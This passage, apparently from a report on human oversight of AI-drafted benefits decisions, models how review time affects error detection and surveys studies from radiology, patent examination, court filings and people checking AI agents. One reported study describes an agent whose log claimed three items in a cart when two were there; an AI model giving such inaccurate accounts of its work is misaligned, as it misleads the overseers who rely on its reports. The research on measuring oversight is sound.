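A very short review may be a guess rather than a hurried check. In Ollman's 1966 *fast-guess model*, a person either guesses immediately, with accuracy no better than chance, or deals with the item properly. Pressure to hurry changes only how often they guess. In a benefits office the guess will usually be "approve", because that is nearly always right.

The office in the earlier example gives half its drafts 110 seconds and the other half ten. On the example curve, the long reviews detect 74% of errors and the short ones detect none, so overall detection is 37%. Detection would be 46% if every draft got the average of 60 seconds, so an analyst who looked up the average time on the curve would overstate the credit for human review.

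Fast guesses also distort the curve. If reviewers instantly approve 10% of drafts whatever the deadline, the measured ceiling falls from 95% to 85.5%. The office might conclude that some errors are impossible to find, when reviewers missed them because they didn't check those drafts.

The model is incomplete, however, because later experiments found that accuracy still rose with time after researchers had set aside or prevented the guesses. Most psychologists now favour models in which people accumulate evidence until they have enough to decide. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* (De Boeck and Jeon, 2019) describes one of these, the diffusion model, in which a separate parameter represents how certain a person wants to be before responding. A reviewer in a hurry can settle for less certainty without guessing outright. So an analyst should look for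 a cluster of very short reviews in which the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, treat it separately, and expect detection to rise gradually with time in the rest.

### Why logged times mislead

The office's software probably records how long each draft stays open, so it would be easy to compare detection in short and long reviews. But this comparison can wrongly show detection falling as review time rises.

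Suppose that the office has easy drafts, with τ = 30 seconds, and hard ones, with τ = 120 seconds. Both have the onset and ceiling of the running example. Detection would be:

| Draft | 60-second review | 120-second review |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 92% |
| Hard | 27% | 54% |

Doubling the review time raises detection for both easy and hard drafts. But reviewers can usually tell when a draft is hard, and they slow down. If they spend 60 seconds on easy drafts and 120 on hard ones, the log contains only the 70% detection rate at 60 seconds and the 54% rate at 120, so an extra minute appears to lower detection by 16 percentage points.

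Reviewers also stop when they find something, so a successful review may end after 40 seconds, while a failed one continues until the reviewer gives up. The trained screeners in the airport study took 5.7 seconds on average when they found the bomb and 8.9 seconds when they missed it. This doesn't mean that looking longer made them miss it. De Boeck and Jeon likewise report that correct answers are often faster than wrong ones in complex tasks that demand attention.

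Logs may contain little useful evidence about short reviews. *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* points out that people without a time limit tend to respond once they feel confident, so the data lack accuracy figures for quick responses. In an office, the quick reviews in the log will often be clicks on drafts that looked routine.

The office can remove part of the bias statistically by comparing drafts with the same number of figures, or reviews by the same person. It can't adjust for what it hasn't recorded, such as a reviewer's sense that something about a case was odd. The bias can also go the other way. If the most conscientious reviewers are also the slowest, some of the detection that comes from their skill will appear in the log to come from their extra minutes.

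Self-paced timing is less of a problem when the items are uniform. *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search* (Drury and Forsman, 1996) compared speed-accuracy curves from people who searched until they had finished with curves from fixed search times. Twelve practised subjects did a computer-generated search task, and only one of fifteen comparisons showed a significant difference. Twelve subjects are too few to rule out modest differences. Benefit decisions also vary much more than computer-generated search displays, so the office should set the review times itself for mixed casework.

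### The deadline experiment

The office first needs drafts whose correct answers it knows. Experts check a set of real drafts until they are satisfied they are sound, then make a second version of each with one error added. Each reviewer sees only one version of a given draft. The errors should be of the kinds the software really makes, in realistic proportions, because the mix strongly affects the result. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures that belonged to the wrong company, an error that left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error.

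Next, the office sorts the drafts into difficulty classes, using features it can see in advance, such as how many documents the reviewer must open. It shouldn't sort them by how long reviewers took in the past, since that time depends partly on the reviewers.

The office then assigns a deadline to each review at random. Eight deadlines would cover the running example well: 15, 30, 45, 60, 90, 120, 180 and 240 seconds. Three are 45 seconds or less because the time floor may depend on that part of the curve. Every difficulty class should include all eight deadlines, in random order, so that practice and tiredness affect each deadline equally.

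The office also has to decide whether to announce the deadlines. *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* describes the *response-signal* method as widely used. In this method, people can answer only when a signal such as a beep sounds, and the delay before it varies. If the delay changes from one draft to the next, reviewers can't plan for the signal, so the office can measure how much they have found by the time it sounds. Reviewers who know they have 30 seconds may go straight to the income figure and ignore the rest. That measures ordinary reading less well, but it may be closer to how they would work under a real quota. The office could run the main test with unannounced deadlines and repeat two or three of them with announcements.

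In both versions, the software should accept a decision only at the end of the assigned time. Otherwise a reviewer with a 240-second deadline may answer after 50 seconds, and the test would measure how detection changes with the time available instead of the time used, which is the input to the risk model. If some reviewers answer early anyway, the analyst should still group the results by assigned deadline, because grouping them by the time reviewers chose to spend would bring back the bias that random assignment removed.

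The analyst calculates hit and false-alarm rates for each deadline and difficulty class, applies the correction for guessing or computes d′, and then fits the curve across deadlines. A reasonable starting model has a separate time constant for each class and a common onset and ceiling. The analyst can then check whether the onset or ceiling also needs to vary by class. The fit should weight each deadline by its number of reviews.

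The office would need a fairly large test. If it used two difficulty classes and showed reviewers 100 faulty and 100 sound drafts in each class at each of the eight deadlines, the test would take 3,200 reviews and about 87 hours of work, or a little over four hours each for 20 reviewers. If reviewers found 46 of the 100 errors in one class at 60 seconds, the 95% interval for that point would run from about 36% to 56%, before allowing for differences between reviewers. The fitted curve will be somewhat more precise than any single point because it also uses data from neighbouring deadlines.

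The onset time is harder to establish. If reviewers find none of 100 errors at 15 seconds, the true detection rate could still be as high as 3%. The test can show that the rate is too low to matter, but not that it is zero.

The uncertainty bounds also have to account for each reviewer contributing many results. Two hundred reviews by one person are much less informative about the office than ten reviews by each of 20 people. Lijo simulated this problem for estimates of time saved, using 16 workers with 15 tasks each. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time when they treated the tasks as independent. Resampling whole workers raised this to 91%. Recalculating the estimate with each worker left out in turn, and using wider limits suited to small samples, achieved 95%.

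Half the test drafts contain an error, compared with one in 50 in the office's normal work. Reviewers who keep finding errors will probably look harder, so the test curve is likely to overstate detection in normal work, however large the test is. The office can check for this bias by placing a few known errors in live work.

### When the exponential form fails

The exponential rises fastest immediately after the onset, which makes sense if one glance at the right figure can reveal the error. But some errors show only when the reviewer combines two facts. For example, a draft may state the claimant's income and household size correctly but award a rate that doesn't apply to that combination. A reviewer who has looked up only one of these facts can't tell that the rate is wrong.

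De Boeck and Jeon note that a sequence of steps, each with exponentially distributed times, produces a gamma distribution. For two steps that each take an average of θ seconds, the curve is

D(t) = λ(1 − (1 + (t − δ)/θ) exp(−(t − δ)/θ)) for t > δ

This curve starts almost flat, because reviewers need time for the first step before they can complete the second.

If a reviewer works through a draft in a fixed order and the error is equally likely to be anywhere in it, detection rises in a straight line with review time and reaches its ceiling when the reviewer finishes. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* derives detection curves for this kind of systematic search. Ghylin and colleagues say that inspection data usually fit the random search model well, but a checklist of four figures leads reviewers to search more systematically.

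The following table compares the three shapes. Each has an onset of 20 seconds, a ceiling of 95%, and an average detection time of 60 seconds after the onset for the errors that reviewers eventually find.

| Review time | Exponential | Two steps | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 15% | 4% | 8% |
| 40 s | 27% | 14% | 16% |
| 60 s | 46% | 37% | 32% |
| 120 s | 77% | 80% | 79% |
| 240 s | 93% | 94% | 95% |

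The choice between the exponential and two-step curves hardly matters for reviews of two minutes or longer. At 30 seconds, the exponential curve gives a detection rate more than three times that of the two-step curve. An office that used the exponential curve for errors that follow the two-step curve would expect to catch 3 of its 20 errors in 30-second reviews, but would catch fewer than one on average.

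Data from long reviews will not reveal the mistake. Suppose the two-step curve is correct and the office tests only deadlines of 60, 120 and 240 seconds. An exponential can pass exactly through all three points, with a ceiling of about 95%, a time constant of 44 seconds and an onset of 39 seconds. The true onset is 20 seconds, so the office would wrongly conclude that reviewers find nothing in 35 seconds. Because the exponential has three parameters, the office would need to test more than three deadlines before a good fit counted as evidence for it.

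Laboratory results give a reason to take the slow start seriously. Ivanoff and colleagues say that early data points sometimes rise from the baseline more gradually than the exponential allows, which they call a potentially serious challenge to it. Another possible form comes from Pew's *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic* (1969), which found that in a wide variety of tasks the logarithm of the odds of a correct response rises linearly with response time. That relationship has no onset and no ceiling below 100%. If the office applied it to detection and drew the line through the running curve's values at 60 and 120 seconds, it would estimate that a ten-second review finds 22% of errors, compared with none under the exponential.

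Lijo derived a formula for the ideal checking time from the exponential law, and it failed when the simulated detection curves had a different shape. Other conclusions depend less on the shape. In all 12 comparisons with those curves, a reviewer who overestimated the software checked no longer and missed no fewer errors than one who judged it correctly. More time also helps under every curve in the table above. The office can't predict from theory how much detection to expect just after the onset, so it should put several test deadlines there and compare at least one slow-starting curve with the exponential before it credits short reviews.

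## What studies of review work show about time per item

The deadline experiment needs several assigned review times and a known number of errors, and few studies of real review work have both. Most of the evidence comes from radiology, with some from patent examination, court filings and the checking of AI agents.

### Radiologists with less time

The closest thing to a measured detection curve comes from chest X-rays. In *Lung lesions* (Oestmann, Greene and colleagues, 1988), four observers viewed X-rays of 40 patients with subtle lung cancers, 40 with obvious ones and 40 healthy people, at four viewing times ranging from a quarter of a second to unlimited. They missed more cancers when they had at most one second than when they had at least four. In some conditions they did about as well in four seconds as with unlimited time, but they missed some subtle cancers even with no time limit.

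This design has most of what the invented benefits office would need. The researchers assigned the times, included two levels of difficulty, and used healthy patients to measure false alarms. The condition without a time limit gives an estimate of the ceiling, which leaves three timed points. Estimating the onset time and the time constant uses two of them, so only one is left to check the shape of the curve. Four observers are also too few to show how much people differ, and two-thirds of the images showed a cancer, a far higher share than a radiologist would see in screening.

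The office could copy the study design but not the viewing times, because radiologists can take in much of an X-ray at a glance. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, for example, compares 16 radiologists who saw each mammogram for half a second with 11 who had no time limit. The two groups were different people, so differences in skill could hide an effect of time, although both read about 5,000 scans a year on average. In half a second, a benefits reviewer would read only a word or two of a 240-word draft. Sensing that an image looks abnormal is also easier than finding the wrong figure in a text, so the onset time for drafts must be much longer.

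A better-known experiment used review times closer to those of office work. *The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) describes this pilot study by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey. Five experienced radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 of similar complexity at twice that speed. Readings at normal speed averaged 10 minutes 9 seconds, so the faster ones should have taken about five minutes. Another experienced radiologist then checked the reports for mistakes.

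The five radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. Four of them missed more at double speed. Five of the 16 misses at double speed were in the simplest group of scans, which Sokolovskaya and colleagues take as a sign that hurried readers can miss obvious problems as well as subtle ones.

Because the researchers set the speed, this study is much better evidence about time than a log would be, but it is small. If we treat each scan as independent, the 95% intervals are about 5% to 20% at normal speed and 17% to 39% at double speed. The true uncertainty is larger because only five people read all the scans, and two of them made more mistakes than the others at both speeds.

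The result also can't go straight into the barrier formula, because calculating a detection rate requires the number of major findings present, not the number of scans. Detection fell from 90% to 73% if each set of 60 scans contained 60 major findings, but from 80% to 47% if each contained 30.

Even if the onset time is zero and misses really do rise by a factor of 16/6 when the reading time is halved, two review times are too few to determine a curve. An exponential curve with a ceiling of 100% fits that ratio if the time constant is 5.2 minutes. With a ceiling of 95%, time constants of 3.5 and 2.6 minutes both fit. Detection after one minute is 18% with the 5.2-minute constant and 31% with the 2.6-minute constant. An analyst who wanted to set a minimum review time from this study would have to assume one of these curves.

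### Radiologists at their own pace

Retrospective studies are larger or closer to ordinary practice, but the radiologists in them chose how long to look. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes one by Lazic that compared reporting times for scans with discrepancies and control scans. For 27 CT scans, reporting time averaged 25.8 minutes with a discrepancy and 25.0 without. For 30 X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant.

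Lazic pointed out that being observed can't change radiologists' behaviour in a retrospective study, which is a fair criticism of prospective experiments like Sokolovskaya's. But the null result is weak because reporting times varied so much. With 27 scans in each group, the 95% interval for the CT difference would run from about 8 minutes shorter to 9 minutes longer, so the comparison could have missed a link between errors and much faster reading. Interruptions and report templates also affected the recorded times.

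*Computed tomographic colonography* uses 4,862 CT scans of the colon to compare each radiologist's rate of confirmed polyps with the average time that radiologist spent on scans they called normal. Timing only these scans avoids part of the bias in raw logs and better measures how thoroughly a radiologist searches.

Radiologists who spent longer on normal scans found slightly more polyps. Each 16% increase in reading time was associated with a 1% increase in the detection rate. If that relation held over a wider range, doubling the reading time would be associated with only about a 5% increase in the detection rate. Reading time had no clear link to the share of reported polyps that turned out to be real.

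This seems to conflict with Sokolovskaya's result, in which halving the time more than doubled the misses. One explanation is that the two studies covered different ranges of reading time. The colon scans took 30.5 minutes on average, which may have been long enough that more time would have made little difference for many readers. The colon study also compared different radiologists, so if the most skilled were also the fastest, their skill would hide some of the benefit of extra time. Average times at two centres were 17.4 and 34.6 minutes, so differences in patients or working methods could also matter.

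Longer reviews can also bring more false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports a mammography study in which each extra minute of viewing multiplied the probability of correctly identifying a cancer by 1.12. Among radiologists who were very confident in their assessment, each extra minute also multiplied the risk of a false alarm in women without cancer by 1.42. An office that measured only correct detections would therefore overstate the benefit of the extra minute.

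The radiologists spent more time on images with significant findings and on those they were unsure about, so these figures don't show that an extra minute of looking would cause either change.

Checking written reports is closer to the benefits office's task. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, radiologists looked for errors in 100 Chinese emergency reports at their own pace. The fastest radiologist took 109 seconds per report and the slowest took 193. At those speeds, the office's 1,000 drafts would take between 30 and 54 hours of review a day. A one-minute review is short compared with the time these specialists chose to spend on a similar task. But each radiologist worked at only one pace, so even a detection rate for every reader wouldn't separate the effect of review time from differences between the readers.

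### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Outside the laboratory, a change in the rules can alter review time without the reviewer choosing it, as in patent offices. A patent examiner searches for earlier inventions and decides whether an application meets the legal requirements for a patent. Granting a patent that should have been refused is an escaped error.

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied the effect of review time by using promotions, which reduce the hours a patent examiner gets for each application. According to the summary in Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), examiners search less and grant more patents after such promotions, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average.

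Comparing fast and slow examiners could not support a causal claim, because they may differ in skill or handle different inventions. A promotion changes the time allowed per application for the same examiner. Its date depends on the examiner's career, not on the difficulty of the next application, so the work is less likely to change at the same moment as the hours. Experience is also an unlikely explanation for the decline, since practice should make an examiner better at finding earlier inventions, and experience builds up gradually while the time allowed drops in a step.

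The main remaining doubt is that a promotion can change more than an examiner's hours. If senior examiners work with less supervision, grants may rise for that reason too. An analyst can test this by checking whether promotions that cut hours more have larger effects. Comparing promoted examiners with colleagues of similar experience whose hours did not change would also help.

The drop in search activity supports the causal reading because it suggests a mechanism. An examiner who spends less time searching will find fewer earlier inventions, and an application looks acceptable until someone finds a reason to refuse it. Hurried reviewers at the benefits office will probably also approve more drafts, rather than make a random mix of mistakes.

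For a risk model, this evidence indicates the direction of review time's effect on detection, but not its size. The allowance is the time examiners are given, and they may spend more or less than that on a given application. Patent examination also takes hours per item, so the evidence doesn't show how detection changes between 30 and 90 seconds of review.

### Law students with an AI assistant

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested reviewers on court files. A default judgment lets a creditor win because the defendant hasn't responded. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year, and its staff must check more than a dozen legal requirements in each. Dividing staff hours by the number of cases gives an average of about four minutes each.

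The court's record suggests that this is too little time. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, and the court had granted all six. Because six cases are a small sample, the true detection rate could still be as high as 39%.

The researchers then trained 66 law students and gave each 12 cases. About half worked unaided. The rest used an AI assistant that stated whether each requirement was met and linked its explanation to quotes or tables in the original documents. Both groups had a ten-minute limit per case, with a visible countdown, and could submit earlier. If time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

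The assistant reduced the average time per requirement by 12.8 seconds (25.9%), which implies a fall from about 49 seconds to 37. Each case had seven requirements, so this works out to roughly 5.8 minutes per case without the assistant and 4.3 with it. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points.

Much of the gain in accuracy, though, came from fewer false alarms rather than better detection of faulty cases. The following table applies the previous section's correction for guessing to the shares of faulty and sound cases that the students rejected.

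| Type of defect | Faulty cases | Rejected if faulty, unaided → aided | Rejected if sound, unaided → aided | Corrected detection, unaided → aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent a judgment | 11 | 73% → 82% | 18% → 9% | 67% → 80% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% → 94% | 7% → 9% | 58% → 93% |
| Needs an amended filing | 44 | 86% → 89% | 31% → 18% | 80% → 87% |

The improvement in the first row is one additional faulty case out of 11. In the second row, it is larger, at six more out of 18. For minor defects, the assistant mainly stopped students from rejecting sound filings.

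These numbers should not be combined into a curve, because the two groups differed in more than review time. Court staff caught nothing in four minutes, and unaided students caught 73% of the most serious defects in just under six. But the students had just had 80 minutes of training, worked from an explicit checklist and knew they were in a study, while the court staff had more experience and far more cases. Any of these differences could account for a large part of the gap.

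The ten-minute limit doesn't show how accuracy changes with review time either, because it was the same for everyone and students chose how much of it to use. Worledge and colleagues expect that with a shorter limit, unaided reviewers might fail to check cases thoroughly and fall further behind in accuracy, while the time difference between the groups could shrink because both would use all the time they had.

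A risk model also needs to account for whose errors the reviewers caught. In this experiment, the assistant helped students find defects in creditors' filings. In the benefits office, the AI writes the draft, so the important figure is how often a reviewer notices the AI's errors. Worledge and colleagues report that aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but also followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. The reliability credit for checking an AI's draft would have to be based on the cases in which the assistant erred, which are fewer than the cases in the table.

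### People checking AI output

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) has a design closer to the office's problem. One board-certified radiologist and two residents wrote chest CT reports both from scratch and from simulated AI drafts. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the drafts and add one to three errors to half of them. They knew where each added error was, so they could measure misses directly. The pilot varied the working method and the number of errors. A detection curve would also require assigned deadlines and many more than three readers.

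Checking an agent is harder than checking a draft, because the record of what it did may be long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI agent uses a web browser while a person can watch, intervene and inspect a log. In the first study, participants working with the agent completed 31 attempts at three tasks and got 16 wrong. One participant who was ordering food read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

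That participant spent time checking the agent's account of its work but not the work itself, like a benefits reviewer who reads the summary of a claim without ever opening the claimant's record.

In the second study, participants used three different summaries to judge whether the agent's finished answer was correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary based on the task's requirements. The researchers used this result to build a new interface, which set out those requirements and the agent's assumptions.

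The third study tested the new interface. The researchers report effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Participants found errors faster (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed errors with the old interface (g = 0.85).

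In terms of the detection function, this looks like a shorter time constant with about the same ceiling. With only 12 participants, a moderate gain or loss in accuracy is still possible, and the researchers did not set review times, so they could not find where the curve levels off. The rise in confidence is more worrying for a risk model. People who control their own pace tend to stop when they feel sure, so an interface that makes a wrong answer look well supported could shorten the very reviews that need more time.

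Some organisations judge review by how many decisions they later have to reverse. This takes less work than adding known errors, but it depends on someone noticing the mistakes. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases, so few people can challenge a wrong judgment, and a count of reversals would make a poor review process look good.

Software teams face a similar problem when they count reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Suppose a team starts using AI and doubles its output from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000, while its revert rate stays at 2%. The flat rate is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since the team would probably notice and undo changes that broke the product. But the number of reverts has doubled from 20 a month to 40.

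A flat revert rate also does not show that the team reviews as well as it did before. If 10% of changes used to contain an error and reviewers caught 80% of those, then 2% of changes got through with an error. If only 5% of the AI's changes contain an error and hurried reviewers catch 60% of those, then 2% still get through. The revert rate could therefore stay flat even though reviewers miss twice the share of errors. It also leaves out errors that cause harm slowly, or that programmers fix with a new change instead of a revert.

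### Results that can supply a curve

Of these studies, only the chest X-ray experiment assigned enough different times, with known answers, to trace a detection curve.

| Study | Time per item | Who set the time | Use in a risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestmann and colleagues | 0.25 seconds to unlimited | Researchers | A curve for chest X-rays |
| Sokolovskaya's pilot, in Keen | About 5 and 10 minutes | Researchers | Direction, and a rough ratio of misses |
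| Patent promotions, in Naito | Hours, cut on promotion | Patent office | Direction |
| *Computed tomographic colonography* | 30.5 minutes on average | Radiologists | Weak evidence on the flat part of the curve |
| AuntMinnieEurope | About 1 minute (X-ray) and 25 minutes (CT) | Radiologists | Too imprecise to give a direction |
| Worledge and colleagues | About 37 and 49 seconds per requirement | Law students, up to a limit | Detection at the chosen pace, with and without one tool |
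| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Relative speed only | Participants | Evidence that speed and accuracy can separate |

The studies in which someone other than the reviewer cut the review time agree on the direction of the effect, across tasks lasting from seconds to hours. They are a reasonable basis for rejecting a model with a fixed detection rate, but not for setting a minimum time in seconds. The largest effect, from the CT pilot, comes from comparing five minutes with ten, and an office that copied it would be applying that ratio to the difference between ten seconds and two minutes.

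The office can check its own test against the published results. If it measures no loss of detection when reviewers have half their usual time, it should first ask whether the usual time is already generous, and then whether the test errors were too easy to find. Either explanation would be more likely than that hurry has no effect on reviewers.

### Why a floor belongs to one tool

Worledge and colleagues' assistant saved students time mostly by finding the relevant page. It cut the time spent on most requirements by 24% to 34%. The saving was only 7% for checking that a file included proof of the debt, which students could find in one place, and 18% for tracing who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning. Neither of these smaller savings was statistically significant. A single conversion factor, such as "reviews with the tool need a quarter less time", would therefore be wrong even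 within one type of case.

In the running example, the benefits office's curve has an onset of 20 seconds, a time constant of 60 seconds and a ceiling of 95%, so reviewers reach 70% detection after 100 seconds. If a new screen showed the four figures from the record beside the draft, and this halved both the onset and the time constant, reviewers would reach 70% after 50 seconds. If the office kept its old floor, it would deny credit to some reviews that were now long enough to reach 70% detection. If it set the floor at 50 seconds and the new screen then failed for a day, a 50-second review on the old screen would get credit with a detection rate of only 37%.

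A tool can also speed reviewers up while lowering the ceiling on detection. If a screen showed the AI's summary instead of the record, reviewers might need as little time as with the good screen but never find errors that the summary repeats. If the ceiling fell to 60%, they would detect 44% of errors after 50 seconds and could not reach 70% however long they spent. A floor measured on the good screen would still give these reviews full credit, because the logged times would be the same for both screens.

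Results from Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, make this second case realistic. The researchers gave people questions on which an AI model had low confidence and showed them the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had got wrong. An office that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the tool helped its reviewers, even though it hardly helped them catch the model's errors.

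An office may need to measure a new curve after a software update, even if the reviewer's screen looks the same. Worledge and colleagues built their assistant on GPT-4.1, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, and different ones. If the errors that are easy to find disappear first, the remaining ones take longer to find, and the old minimum review time is too low. The office should therefore record the model version with every curve it measures, and repeat at least the measurements at the shortest deadlines when the version changes.

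## Estimating the shortest possible review for an item of given complexity

The published studies do not give a minimum time for checking a benefits draft, and the office's own deadline experiment would take about 87 hours of work. Before running it, the office can make a first estimate of the minimum by adding up the time each part of a review takes. The *coverage time* of an item is the time a reviewer needs to read all of it and make every required check once. A much shorter review must have left something out, however good the reviewer is.

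### Listing and timing the steps

The estimate starts with a task analysis, a list of everything the reviewer has to read, open, compare and decide. The list should describe a complete review, even if reviewers normally do less. If reviewers usually skip the household size, for example, a list based on what they actually do would leave the time needed to check it out of the minimum.

Someone then times each step on a random selection of drafts, either by sitting with several reviewers or from screen recordings. In the invented benefits office, the results are:

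| Step | Time | Repetitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the 240-word draft | 60 s | 1 | 60 s |
| Find the right page of the claimant's record | 10 s | 4 | 40 s |
| Find the figure, compare it and decide whether it matches | 5 s | 4 | 20 s |
| Coverage time | | | 120 s |

Each lookup takes 15 seconds, so the four lookups take 60 seconds, as long as the reading. Timing the steps separately also helps the office notice omissions. If whole reviews average 75 seconds instead of 120, the 45-second difference equals the time for three lookups, and a supervisor should find out whether reviewers are skipping them.

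The 120 seconds is a typical time. Someone who reads 300 words a minute and needs only 10 seconds per lookup would finish in 88 seconds. To show that a particular review was incomplete, the office should use the 88-second figure, because a 100-second review might have covered everything. If it wants a time in which most of its staff can finish the whole review, 120 seconds is a better starting point, though it may need to add a margin for slower readers.

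### How fast people read

The reading time in the table is based on *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the 240-word draft takes 60.5 seconds to read. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would take 48 to 82 seconds.

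Textbooks often give 300 words a minute as the normal reading speed, but Brysbaert concludes that such figures are too high. An office that used 300 would allow about 12 seconds too little for each draft, or almost three and a half hours across its 1,000 drafts a day.

Even 238 words a minute may be too fast for reviewing, because reading for understanding is easier than reading to find a mistake. Brysbaert describes some old reading tests that are closer to a reviewer's task, in which students read short paragraphs and marked a word in each that did not make sense. They read about 309 words a minute when the text was easy enough for a twelve-year-old. With college-level text, they read 212 words a minute on one test and 130 to 154 on another, although these speeds include the time they took to mark the words. At 130 to 212 words a minute, the benefits draft would take 68 to 111 seconds to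 read.

The psychologist Miles Tinker objected to the harder tests because students could trade accuracy for speed on them. That objection is reasonable for a test of reading speed, but reviewers face the same trade-off. If they must check the four figures and also judge whether the draft's reasoning makes sense, the office should probably allow more than 60 seconds for reading.

Training may not make reviewers much faster. In 1959 the reading researcher Guy Buswell claimed that college students could read 100 to 300 words a minute faster without doing worse on comprehension tests. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues were much more sceptical in their 2016 review of the science of reading, *So much to read, so little time*. According to Brysbaert, they explained that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, because the eyes have to stop to take in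 text, each stop yields only a limited amount, and moving to the next stop takes time. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*, Elizabeth Schotter also urges scepticism about any method that promises to double or triple reading speed with complete understanding.

Brysbaert quotes a rough estimate that readers see about seven letters clearly each time their eyes stop, and make about four stops a second. The draft has around 1,440 characters with spaces, so it would need 206 stops, or 51 seconds. A reviewer can skip words and guess them from context, but guessing is not much use when the error is one wrong digit. Buswell's comprehension tests are weak evidence about reviewing because a student can understand a passage without noticing every figure in it.

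Scanning for particular words is faster, at about 650 words a minute according to the reading researcher Ronald Carver. At that speed, a reviewer could locate the four figures in 22 seconds and finish the lookups after 82 seconds in total. If the office decides to require only this, it should take credit only for catching errors in the four figures, because a reviewer who scans for numbers may not notice that the draft refuses the claim for the wrong reason.

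### Why errors can turn up before full coverage

On the office's curve, detection is no better than guessing before the onset time of 20 seconds. The coverage time is 120 seconds. Between the two, a reviewer can find errors only in the parts already checked.

Suppose that the reviewer looks up each figure on reaching it in the text, and that the figures are evenly spaced. Every 30 seconds, the reviewer reads 60 words and makes one lookup. An error in the first figure can come to light within 30 seconds, while an error in the fourth has to wait until near the end. If errors are equally likely in each figure, the share of the draft covered sets an upper limit on detection:

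| Review time | Share covered | Detection on the example curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 25% | 15% |
| 60 s | 50% | 46% |
| 90 s | 75% | 65% |
| 120 s | 100% | 77% |

Detection stays below coverage because reviewers sometimes look at an error and miss it. After 120 seconds, they have checked everything once but still missed 23% of the errors, some of which they would find on a second look.

The office can also use the comparison to check a fitted curve. If reviewers appear to find 70% of errors in 60 seconds, either the lookups are faster than the office thought or the errors are concentrated near the beginning. The office should find out which before it relies on the curve.

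The onset time also depends on the order of work. A reviewer who reads the whole draft before opening the record cannot finish the first lookup in under 75 seconds. An onset time of 20 seconds would be far too short for that reviewer, even though the coverage time is the same.

Partial reviews are riskier when the software makes errors more often in some figures than in others. If half of the errors are in the fourth figure, a reviewer who always works from the top and stops after 90 seconds can find at most 50% of them, instead of the 75% in the table. An office that grants credit for partial reviews could reduce this risk by varying the order of the figures on screen.

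### How test designers identify answers that came too fast

Educational researchers have a similar problem with tests whose results do not matter to the people taking them. Some test-takers click answers without considering the questions, and researchers call each of these answers a *rapid guess*. In 2005 Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed a measure called response time effort. The analyst sets a time threshold for each question, treats faster answers as guesses, and calculates the share of a person's answers that took long enough. Someone who meets the threshold on 36 of 40 questions scores 0.9.

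*Rapid‐guessing behavior* (Wise, 2017) reports that very short response times indicate disengagement in high-stakes tests as well, which makes the idea more relevant to paid reviewers. *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests* (Wise and Gao, 2017) notes that the measure is meant for questions that have set options and that people must answer before moving on. A benefits review fits this description if the reviewer has to approve or reject each draft before opening the next. If reviewers can leave a draft and come back, the office has to add up the time from each visit.

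The simplest threshold is a single time for every question. *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* mentions three seconds as a rule of thumb, depending on how long the question takes to read. An average reader gets through only 12 words of the benefits draft in that time. Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values*, also object that a uniform threshold ignores differences between questions.

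**Inspecting the distribution.** If some people guess and others try, a chart of response times often has two humps, and the analyst sets the threshold at the lowest point between them. The office would need only its log of review times for similar drafts. If half its reviews take around 10 seconds and half around 110, with a similar proportional spread in each group, the low point is near 33 seconds. This method separates fast reviews from slow ones but doesn't show that the slow ones are adequate. A 40-second review would count as genuine even though it covers only a third of the draft. If everyone hurries and all the reviews take about 30 seconds, the chart has one hump and the method gives no threshold.

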